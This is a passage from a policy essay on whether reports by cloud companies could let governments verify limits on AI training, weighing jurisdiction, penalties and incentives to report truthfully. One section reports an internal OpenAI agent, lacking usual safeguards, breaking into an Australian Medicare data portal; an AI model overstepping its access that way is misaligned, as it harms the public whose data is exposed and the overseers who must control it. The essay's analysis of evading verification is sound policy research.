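India wanted reassurance too. It is not strictly neutral, since its delegation was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led effort to build AI supply chains without China, but it had no more warning of the ban than anyone else. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said afterwards that American officials had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He described this as an understanding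 and added, "I think that was an assurance". In one way this is worth more than a promise from Microsoft, because it comes from the government that would order a cutoff. But that government can change its mind, and India would have no court in which to enforce the assurance.

France worries that Americans will read its files. Malaysia, whose debate Rubio cited in the November cable, also faces the threat of trade penalties for what Americans find. When its trade ministry introduced chip permits in July 2025, it publicly sided with Washington by saying it stood firm against attempts to get around export controls.

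The French solution would be harder to copy in Malaysia, because the November rule's license exemption there covers only American companies. Malaysia could insist on local ownership, but a local operator modeled on S3NS would then need a US license to buy the chips.

### What changes when a local company signs

Suppose the French government wanted a report on whether anyone had trained a forbidden model in a Microsoft data center near Paris. An executive of Microsoft France might sign the report, but she would depend on what her American colleagues told her, so she could sign a false report without knowing it. For example, American law prevents Google from giving details of the demands it receives under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers intelligence rather than crime. Google's representative said that its French staff knew nothing more precise than the published range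 of 0 to 500.

She might also worry about her job. Latombe said that Microsoft had dismissed Carniaux a few days after he testified to the Senate. De Bilbao replied that the departure had nothing to do with the testimony, and Latombe offered no evidence of a link. Even so, a government relying on local staff to speak up would want to know they could do so safely.

If S3NS ran the data center, a company under Thales's control would sign the report. S3NS would have the customer contracts and bills itself, and a French court could punish its managers for lying about them. An American order to Google for the customer list should produce nothing, because Google does not have the list and has no power to demand it. For the French government, a report from S3NS would be a real improvement on one from Microsoft.

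A foreign company is not completely protected from American law, because the CLOUD Act can reach it if it does enough business in the United States. Thales sells components for American passports, among other things, so an American prosecutor could try to serve an order on it directly. Thales would be better placed to resist than Microsoft France, since its headquarters are in France and its largest shareholder is the French state.

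That shareholder reassures the French government but would not reassure everyone else. If China or Indonesia wanted to know what was running at S3NS, the report would come from a company that the French government can command. When the verifier is a third country, the objection to American jurisdiction also applies to French jurisdiction. Requiring a local operator, as China does for foreign clouds on its territory, gives the host state a signatory it can hold to account, but not one that every government can trust.

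The American supplier also keeps some influence over what a local operator can report. S3NS relies on Google's software, and if that software counted chip-hours wrongly, S3NS could unknowingly issue a false clean report. Thales can read the code, so tampering would be risky for Google, but Thales would have to spot it among constant updates to about thirty certified services.

Refusing the updates would leave new security flaws unfixed. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if there is a problem with updates. Chatelain told the hearing that, according to ANSSI, attackers take an average of five days to find and exploit a flaw in a system without updates, and that other experts had said 24 hours. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, thought the risk would take much longer to become serious, a matter of half-years, because attackers usually have to get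 past several layers of defense. Both could be right, since attackers may exploit one flaw quickly and still fail to reach anything important. But an intruder who got far enough to alter the usage logs could make the operator's report worthless. The Sénat inquiry rejected arrangements like Bleu's as a lasting solution because they would keep France dependent on American technology and exposed to a cutoff.

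Local ownership also doesn't remove American control over chips, because US export rules apply to the hardware no matter who owns it. Renting 800 of Nvidia's H100s to a Chinese company would put S3NS over the threshold in the November rule, and the chips would need a license just as they would in a Microsoft data center. This may soon become a practical question for S3NS, because Google's representative said in May 2026 that the AI part of Google's cloud catalogue would reach S3NS before the end of the year.

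The US government can also use its control over chips to demand information from foreign companies. G42 has already given Washington binding assurances. The US could ask a European operator for similar assurances in return for its next shipment of chips, and the operator would then report to Washington as well as to its own government.

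## Why China would discount the reports

Unlike France, which can choose who runs its cloud, China would have no say in who runs the foreign data centers it would most want to know about, because they belong to American companies and are in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. They make verification a key part of it because the two sides do not trust each other. China would want to know whether an American developer was training an undeclared model or one that exceeded the limit. If inspectors were watching the largest data centers inside the United States, an obvious way to evade them would be to train the model in the Gulf or South-East Asia.

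Some of these sites could be big enough to matter. Microsoft's licenses for the Emirates cover the equivalent of 81,900 A100 chips in all, and an A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If Microsoft installed them all and used them for one job at 40 percent of peak speed, they would manage:

81,900 × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that rate they would take about 113 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies are also planning larger sites. In May 2025, G42, OpenAI, Oracle and others announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

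China has no jurisdiction over these data centers, and it is losing the Chinese customers inside them. Chinese companies have rented computing in overseas data centers, but the November rule now requires licenses to serve large Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. A tenant sees little beyond its own machines, but it might notice if the operator suddenly needed capacity back.

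Even if the existing reports were completely accurate, they would not give China the information it wants, because BIS designed them to catch Chinese users. If an American developer trained a barred model in Amazon's data center in Johor, Amazon could comply with both of the 2026 rules without reporting it. The shipment reports would be the most useful to China, which could use the number of chips to calculate the most computing that could have taken place. For China to learn more than that, the companies would have to write a new kind of report, and China would need a reason to believe it.

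### A rival's companies reporting on their own side

China would have to consider that the company writing the report might be breaking the limit itself or profiting from the breach. Google trains its Gemini models on its own cloud. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, while OpenAI has promised Oracle a great deal of business. The French senators had a different concern. They feared that Washington would force Microsoft to act against its customers, though Microsoft itself gains nothing by handing over French health records.

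All four companies also work for the US military. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose these four to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. If the barred model were military, China would be asking a defense contractor to report on its client's secret project.

France can also question Microsoft's local executives under oath and move its ministries' business elsewhere. China could retaliate against a company's sales in China, but it would first have to find out that the company's report was false, and it could not summon the manager of a data center in Abu Dhabi or seize the usage logs. An Emirati official who discovered the truth might hesitate to tell Beijing, since the Emirates depend on American licenses for their chips.

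### The H20 summons

Beijing has already shown distrust of an American company over AI hardware. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could be sold in China under US export rules. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reported that the regulator wanted explanations and supporting documents. The regulator said that some US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American experts had disclosed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* explains that the lawmakers' demand came from a bipartisan bill of May 2025.

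An Nvidia spokesperson denied the allegation, saying that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). In its notice, the regulator gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. It inferred a danger from what American politicians wanted and what engineers could build, much as the French senators had reasoned from what American law allowed.

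The denial did not settle the matter. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over the previous few weeks discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work.

Distrust may not have been the only motive, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the more powerful H200s, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. The H20 episode is therefore good evidence that Beijing will reject an American company's assurance when it has another reason to, but it does not prove that Beijing would reject all of them.

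China could check the H20 more easily than it could check a workload report, though. Its engineers could buy the chips, take them apart and watch what they sent over a network. They could do none of this with a data center in Johor. The summons also points to a problem for any technical solution, because a function that lets a verifier confirm a chip's location closely resembles the tracking function that alarmed the regulator.

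### China's response to the November rule

China objected to the November rule within a day of its announcement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it typical "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual phrase for applying American law outside the United States, which the French also complain about. The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

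Neither ministry mentioned the reporting duties, but China would find it awkward to rely on reports that exist only because of a rule it considers illegitimate. Its opposition could also make the reports less complete. For example, an American company might ask a customer in Kuala Lumpur to name its ultimate parent. If that parent is Chinese and fears punishment at home for helping to enforce American controls, it has a reason not to answer.

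Who receives a report may matter to China as well. On September 28, Guo said that China valued the central role of the United Nations in governing AI and was willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). When a journalist asked his colleague Mao Ning in November about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, she objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Reporting only to a US agency would be a very closed arrangement. China might treat the same facts differently if they went to a body where it had a seat, although the companies would still have written the reports.

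### American clouds with Chinese operators

China allows American cloud services on its territory, but on strict terms. A Chinese data center company, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's Azure in mainland China under license. Two other Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate Amazon's cloud in Beijing and Ningxia. Customers sign contracts with the Chinese operator and need separate accounts from those they use elsewhere. In 2017 Amazon sold Sinnet the hardware in Beijing for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, explaining that Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some of the technology. China has since loosened its ownership rules in a few pilot zones.

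Under these terms, Beijing accepts American software as long as a Chinese company holds the license and the customer contracts. Officials who want to know who is using Azure in Shanghai can order 21Vianet to show them the records, so they do not need to believe Microsoft. The rules also served a commercial purpose by helping to shelter Alibaba and other Chinese cloud companies from competition. Because the arrangement relies on control rather than trust, it is not evidence that China would accept an American company's report without being able to check it.

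China could not get the same terms abroad. The Emirates and Malaysia decide who may operate data centers on their territory, and a company headquartered in China needs a US license to receive advanced chips in either country. American developers would also object, since a Chinese operator would have physical access to the machines that store their models. Without control of the building, China could at most ask to see the records, and would then have to decide whether they were genuine.

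### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have mostly agreed to talk, and no published US-China statement from 2025 or 2026 provides for checking AI workloads or verifying any other AI commitment.

Their one substantive promise before that came in November 2024, when President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, proposed building on this with an official dialogue about military AI.

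After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced AI talks as a formal outcome, but the United States at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The paper warned that competition between the two countries left the talks vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

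Later that month Xi visited Washington. China's list of eight results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it uses "super intelligence" for AI and schedules the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. Neither version gives anyone a right to inspect or receive records. Either government could use the incident channel to tell the other about a barred training run, but neither version requires it to.

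In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, and Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Workload reports would do little to help check compliance with the agreement, because a targeting program can run on the same chips in the same way whether or not an officer has to approve its output.

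Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries might turn AI commitments into claims that each could check. It covers methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and describes some as much more mature than others. The same day, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the official dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments took up that idea, each would soon have to ask how it could tell whether the other's developers had complied.

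### The same objection to Chinese companies

Western governments distrust Chinese companies much as China would distrust American ones, often citing China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. In 2018, Australia excluded from its 5G mobile networks any supplier likely to be subject to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions, which ruled out Huawei. Huawei produced a Chinese law firm's opinion that no law obliged it to plant backdoors, and its chairman offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with foreign governments, but Australia kept the ban. Beijing could reply that the Americans had done what they accused Huawei of, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

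The case of TikTok, the video app then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance, is closer still because the proposed inspector was a hyperscaler. TikTok offered to keep American users' data on Oracle's servers in the United States and to let Oracle examine its source code. The US government decided that it couldn't trust ByteDance to keep to the arrangement and might not detect a violation. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale or a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

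More recently, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Tao's Global Times article *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Microsoft, meanwhile, offers DeepSeek's R1 model to Azure customers. These customers can rely on Microsoft to handle their data, so the arrangement resembles China's own for Azure, in which a domestic company controls the machines that run foreign software.

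American companies are freer than Chinese ones to fight their government in court, but this would reassure China less than it reassures a foreign bank. Even a judge who is independent of the president applies American law, and would be unlikely to make a company reveal a secret military project to Beijing.

If both governments are right that a company cannot be relied on to defy its own state, a clean report from either side's companies is worth very little to the other. Suppose China thinks there is a probability *v* that a barred run took place, and a probability *q* that the company would file a clean report anyway. If the company always files a clean report when there was no barred run, the probability of a violation after China reads one is:

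*vq* ÷ (*vq* + 1 − *v*)

With *v* at 30 percent and *q* at 90 percent, the report lowers China's estimate only to about 28 percent. If China thought the company would hide a violation 10 percent of the time, the same report would lower it to about 4 percent. These figures are made up, but they show that the report's value depends almost entirely on *q*. A report of a violation would be far more convincing, since an American company would have little reason to invent one.

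American officials would face the same calculation with a clean report from Alibaba, which also runs data centers in Malaysia. If they would not accept it as proof that no Chinese developer had broken the limit, they can hardly expect China to accept an equivalent report from Microsoft. Malaysia might reasonably choose a lower *q* for both companies, because it is not a rival of either country and can check the companies' reports against its own police and customs records.

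## Whether a company gains by reporting truthfully

China and the companies' defenders disagree first about *q*, the probability that a company would file a clean report if someone had broken the rule. Suppose a neutral state, less wary than China, makes the same calculation but puts the probability of a violation (*v*) at 20 percent.

Out of 100 such cases, 80 would involve no violation and produce 80 clean reports. If *q* is 0.9, the other 20 cases would produce 18 more. The neutral state cannot tell the 98 clean reports apart, so the chance that any one of them is false is 18 ÷ 98, or 18.4 percent. The table adds the results for two other values of *q*:

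| *q* | False clean reports per 100 cases | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 18.4% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.4% |

When *q* is 1, the report is worthless as evidence, because the company would have filed it whatever had happened. To lower its estimate to 5 percent, the neutral state would have to believe that the company leaves no more than about one violation in five unreported. For an estimate of 1 percent, the limit would be about one in 25.

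Additional clean reports add little reassurance, because a company that hid a violation in January will almost certainly hide it in February too. If each of twelve monthly reports had an independent 90 percent chance of missing a violation, a full year of clean reports would lower the estimated chance of a violation to 6.6 percent. Because the reports are not independent, the estimate would stay close to 18.4 percent.

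A violation goes unreported if the company doesn't notice it, or notices and keeps quiet. If the company notices with probability *k* and then reports with probability *h*:

*q* = 1 − *kh*

Penalties and lost sales mostly affect *h*. A perfectly honest company that noticed only half of all violations would have a *q* of 0.5, so its clean report would lower the neutral state's estimate only to 11 percent.

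### Penalties in Washington and elsewhere

A person who knowingly signs a false report to BIS risks prison, but the fines for the company are small relative to the income of a firm like Microsoft. BIS's *Penalties* lists criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and a maximum administrative fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If H100s cost $30,000 each, a shipment of 800 is worth $24 million and the maximum administrative fine is $48 million. Microsoft's operating income in the year to June 2026 was $155 billion, which is more than $48 million every three hours.

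Larger shipments bring larger fines. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for unlawful exports to China, according to Mondaq (2026). That was the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Peters, an enforcement official at the bureau, still called the current maximum fines insufficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

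More seriously, BIS can bar a company from exporting at all for up to ten years after certain convictions, including for false statements. A hyperscaler under such an order could not send new chips to its own foreign data centers. But Washington wants American companies to build those data centers, so it seems unlikely to do this to Microsoft or Amazon over one customer. The prison terms are probably the stronger deterrent in practice.

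According to Mondaq, BIS can still reduce penalties for companies that promptly report their own violations, even in cases involving chips and China. A manager who discovers that a customer has broken the rules therefore has a reason to tell BIS before somebody else does.

The penalties a foreign government can threaten for false reporting depend heavily on the country. Under Malaysia's penal code, knowingly giving false information to an official carries up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 2,000 ringgit (about $500), or both. The maximum prison term rises to two years if the information concerns a crime. Other Malaysian laws might apply, but a company would fear this general offense far less than its American equivalent.

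The European Union can cost a company much more money. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had said in 2014 that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically, but the Commission found that Facebook staff already knew this was possible. Facebook said the errors were unintentional.

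The law in that case allowed fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide turnover. If the EU set the same ceiling for false workload reports, Microsoft could owe about $3.3 billion. Renting out 800 H100s might earn $21 million a year, so lying about them would be profitable only if the chance of a maximum fine were below about 0.6 percent. But the EU would first have to require such reports.

China has the weakest hand outside its own territory, because an American prosecutor would have little reason to bring a case on its behalf.

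### The revenue at stake

The earlier estimate of what lying would cost Microsoft depends mostly on the assumption that customers throughout the world would react. Microsoft took in $161.0 billion outside the United States in the year to June 2026, up from $137 billion the year before. Losing 5 percent of the latest figure would mean losing about $8 billion, nearly 400 times the rent.

Suppose instead that Microsoft deceived Malaysia and only Malaysian customers cared. Microsoft does not publish its sales there, but Malaysia accounts for about half of one percent of the world economy outside the United States. If it accounts for the same share of Microsoft's sales outside the United States, Microsoft sells about $0.8 billion a year there, and losing 5 percent of that would cost $40 million. That is only about twice the rent, so lying would be profitable if the chance of getting caught were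 below roughly 50 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in the earlier case.

A small host state therefore gets most of its protection from other countries' customers. A German bank might well drop Microsoft if it learned that the company had lied to Malaysia's trade ministry, but it might also decide that a dispute about a Chinese tenant in Johor had nothing to do with its own files. Host states would be better protected if they agreed in advance to share evidence of false reports and respond together.

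No single foreign government can threaten these companies with a loss comparable to losing the American market. Microsoft had $170.8 billion of revenue in the United States, and no other country accounted for more than 10 percent of its total. Amazon, whose figures include online retail as well as cloud computing, had 2025 sales of $489.7 billion in the United States and $45.9 billion in Germany, its largest foreign market. Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, an unofficial summary of Oracle's annual report, lists fiscal 2026 revenue of $44.5 billion from the Americas and $7.6 billion from Asia Pacific.

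The US government also has power over much of the companies' foreign revenue, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips they can send abroad. That power would make honest reporting more likely if the government wanted the truth to come out. But if a truthful report would embarrass the government, the companies would have a reason to stay silent, and Malaysia could not offer them enough to outweigh it.

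### Admissions against interest

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what a listener can learn from an informant who would like to mislead them, when the informant can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to guess it exactly, while the informant wants the guess to be off by a fixed amount.

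Suppose a company reports the share of a data center's chips used for training, and wants the government's estimate to be 0.1 below the true share. The company cannot convey the exact share, because the government would expect it to understate the figure and would correct for that, and the company would then understate it further.

But the company can truthfully choose between "low", meaning below 0.7, and "high", meaning above it. The government would guess the middle of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. If the true share is 0.7, the company wants a guess of 0.6, halfway between those two guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers to say "low" if the share is smaller and "high" if it is larger, so in both cases it prefers to report truthfully.

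The government learns more when the company says "high", which the company would rather avoid, because "high" leaves only 30 percent of the range and the other word leaves 70 percent. If the company wanted the government's guess to be off by 0.25 or more, the government would learn nothing. Real companies face leaks and penalties, which the example leaves out, so a government might learn somewhat more from their reports.

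The same logic makes a confession much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose again that *v* is 20 percent and the company hides nine violations in ten, and that a company with no violation wrongly reports one only once in a thousand cases. After an admission, the chance that there really was a violation is:

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 96 percent

A clean report from the same company would barely move the neutral state's estimate.

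A report's credibility also depends on whose interests it hurts. If Amazon reported that a Chinese customer in Johor had exceeded the limit, it would lose a customer but please Washington, so Beijing might suspect a political motive. If Amazon reported that an American developer had secretly trained a barred model there, it would anger both the developer and the US government, so Beijing would have strong reason to believe it. But Amazon would be least likely to file that kind of report.

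Andrew Kydd applied the theory to diplomacy in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003). He argued that a mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that its opponent is determined to fight, even if that is false, hoping to make that side back down. Each side can see this and may ignore the warning. A mediator who favors one side can be more convincing when advising that side to concede.

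A neutral inspector could have a similar problem. If Singapore mainly wanted a US-China agreement to survive, it might be tempted to report that there were no violations. China would learn more from such a report if it came from someone who wanted to find a violation, such as a Chinese inspector or perhaps one of Amazon's American competitors.

### Microsoft's correction of its Exchange Online account

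Foreign governments do not yet receive workload reports, so they have no record of how truthful such reports are. Disputes about security offer some indirect evidence, but the sample is skewed because successful concealment never becomes public and honest reports seldom make the news.

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department discovered the break-in and alerted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and outside experts, linked the hackers to China and blamed the break-in on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

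On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published what it presented as the results of its finished technical investigation. It said that a system crash in 2021 had left a copy of the key in a file, that engineers had then moved the file to a less secure network, and that the hackers had probably taken the key from there. Microsoft later realized that it had never found a file containing the key.

Microsoft told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. It said in a written reply that describing how it was considering an update would disclose legally privileged information. It promised to reassess the post once the investigation was complete.

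Microsoft seems to have made an honest mistake at first, since it was pursuing 46 hypotheses and had evidence that made this one plausible. Leaving the post up for months after conceding the error is harder to excuse. The wrong account was itself somewhat damaging, because in it Microsoft admitted to handling a key carelessly. But the truth was worse for the company, because it did not know how the hackers had got the key. A verifier should therefore ask whether a company that admits fault might be choosing the less damaging of two stories.

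The board, which had no power to compel testimony, heard the truth about four months before people who relied on the public post. Britain was in a weaker position during the response to the attack. The British victims had not bought Microsoft's enhanced logging, so the country's National Cyber Security Centre had more difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about the hackers' earlier activity.

The board also thanked Microsoft for cooperating fully and believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. Local 10 (2024), an American broadcaster, reported that after the review came out, Microsoft said it was adding stronger sensors and logs to detect attackers. That June, Brad Smith told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Joyce (2024) credited the company with a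 significant effort to improve its security.

So Microsoft was fairly candid with people who kept asking specific questions, but slow to volunteer the same facts to everyone else. That is mildly encouraging for a foreign government with the right to question the company, but not for one that only reads its statements. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so foreign governments cannot count on the board to question Microsoft next time.

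### Chinese engineers on Pentagon systems

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the work, but often lacked the technical skill to tell what the engineers were doing. The arrangement had lasted about a decade and was critical to Microsoft winning the federal government's cloud business.

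Microsoft repeatedly said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica then obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department, and found that it didn't mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. Microsoft could still have told somebody at the Pentagon in another way. But the plan was an obvious place to disclose the arrangement, and Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to leave it out.

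Microsoft soon said it would stop using engineers in China to support the Pentagon. Dudley and Burke (2025) found in *Microsoft Used China-Based Support for Multiple U.S. Agencies, Potentially Exposing Sensitive Data* that it had also used its global workforce to support other federal clients, including the Justice Department. ProPublica reported that in August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced both a letter of concern to Microsoft about a "breach of trust" and an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security.

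This case is a reason not to rely on commercial incentives alone. Microsoft badly wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon had its own security officials and could cancel contracts. Even so, the Pentagon seems to have missed or overlooked the practice for years. Malaysia's trade ministry would have much less leverage over Microsoft.

The case also casts some doubt on the argument that large secrets leak quickly. On the earlier assumption of 50 people with a 1 percent chance each of talking in a given year, the chance that a secret survives for ten years is:

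0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent

Many more than 50 people must have known about the escorts, but they may not have thought there was anything to expose, because Microsoft treated the arrangement as permitted. People are more likely to come forward about something they recognize as a lie, so a false report to a government might leak sooner than an omission like this one.

That is a good reason for a verifier to ask narrow questions. If a form had asked Microsoft to name every country from which engineers could work on the system, whoever signed it would have made a false statement by leaving out China. The Pentagon later banned personnel in China from working on its systems and required companies to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

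### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI is an AI developer, so its conduct is less direct evidence about Microsoft or Amazon. But it was in much the same position as a cloud company that discovers a breach in a foreign country before the government does.

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents from the Australian parliament to show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public.

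OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to report it. A stronger incentive to be honest might have shortened the second delay, but would probably have done less to shorten the first. The Australian government was also delayed. Services Australia didn't notice the email until the following afternoon, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

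Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Deputy leader Richard Marles said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post citing the Guardian. Altman may not have known about the breach by then.

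OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He promised immediate notification in future and supported mandatory reporting. A representative of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days.

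The explanation is plausible, and Microsoft had done something similar in 2023, when it waited to contact the US cybersecurity agency until it could confirm more details. Wanting to be certain is an innocent reason to wait, but waiting also delays embarrassment, and an outsider can rarely tell which motive mattered more.

OpenAI told Australia about a breach that the country had not discovered. Albanese said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The disclosure is evidence that an American company will sometimes report embarrassing facts to a foreign government.

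The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records. This claim helped the company, so it needs more checking than the admission, which is easy to believe because it hurt OpenAI. Services Australia could at least examine its own systems, but a foreign government would have no records of its own to check for an American data center.

A similar delay could badly weaken a limit on AI training. The Emirati cluster in the earlier example would need about 113 days to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If a verifier learned of the run 83 days after it began, as Australia did with the breach, the training would already be nearly three-quarters complete. A rule requiring companies to report violations within a few days of discovering them would have shortened Australia's wait by most of the last four weeks, but not by the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed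 the breach.

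## Whether US law can make a report silent or false

Microsoft and OpenAI chose when to admit what had gone wrong, but US law can take that choice away from a company. Suppose the FBI is investigating a customer who rents H100s from Amazon in Johor, and Amazon sends Malaysia's trade ministry a monthly report on who uses the chips there. The FBI might want Amazon to hand over the customer's records, keep quiet about having done so, change its systems so that agents can watch the customer, or even tell the ministry that the customer doesn't exist. Federal statutes let the government require Amazon to turn over records, stay silent and, within limits, provide technical help, but no known statute lets it order Amazon to lie to the ministry.

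### Handing over data

The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand any records Amazon controls, including those its Malaysian subsidiary created. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which the CLOUD Act amended, they need only a subpoena, rather than a warrant, to obtain a customer's name, the times and lengths of its sessions, the types of service it used and how it paid. The 1986 act covers "remote computing services", meaning computer storage or processing offered to the public over a communications system, so renting out chips appears to qualify. Amazon could ask a judge to quash or narrow the demand.

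Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) separately lets intelligence agencies monitor foreigners outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorize this for up to a year at a time. A special court approves the surveillance procedures but not each target. Agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year this way, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

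The officials then send each company a directive. One directive, which appears in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022), bound the company's officers, employees and agents, and its "affiliates, subsidiaries, assigns and successors". The court would struggle to punish a manager in Johor for refusing, but it could hold the American parent in contempt for not making her comply.

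Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers, did nearly everything a foreign customer could ask of an American company to fight government directives, and its users knew nothing about it. In November 2007 the government began serving it with directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that section 702 replaced the following year. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the searches were unconstitutional. It lost in April 2008, and the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, until it obeyed. Yahoo gave in, and lost its appeal that August. The appeal court removed the company's name from the opinion it published in January 2009, and most of the documents stayed secret until 2014.

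Section 702 has lapsed, but court orders already in force allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it to April 30, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, and then to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), but did not renew it before that deadline.

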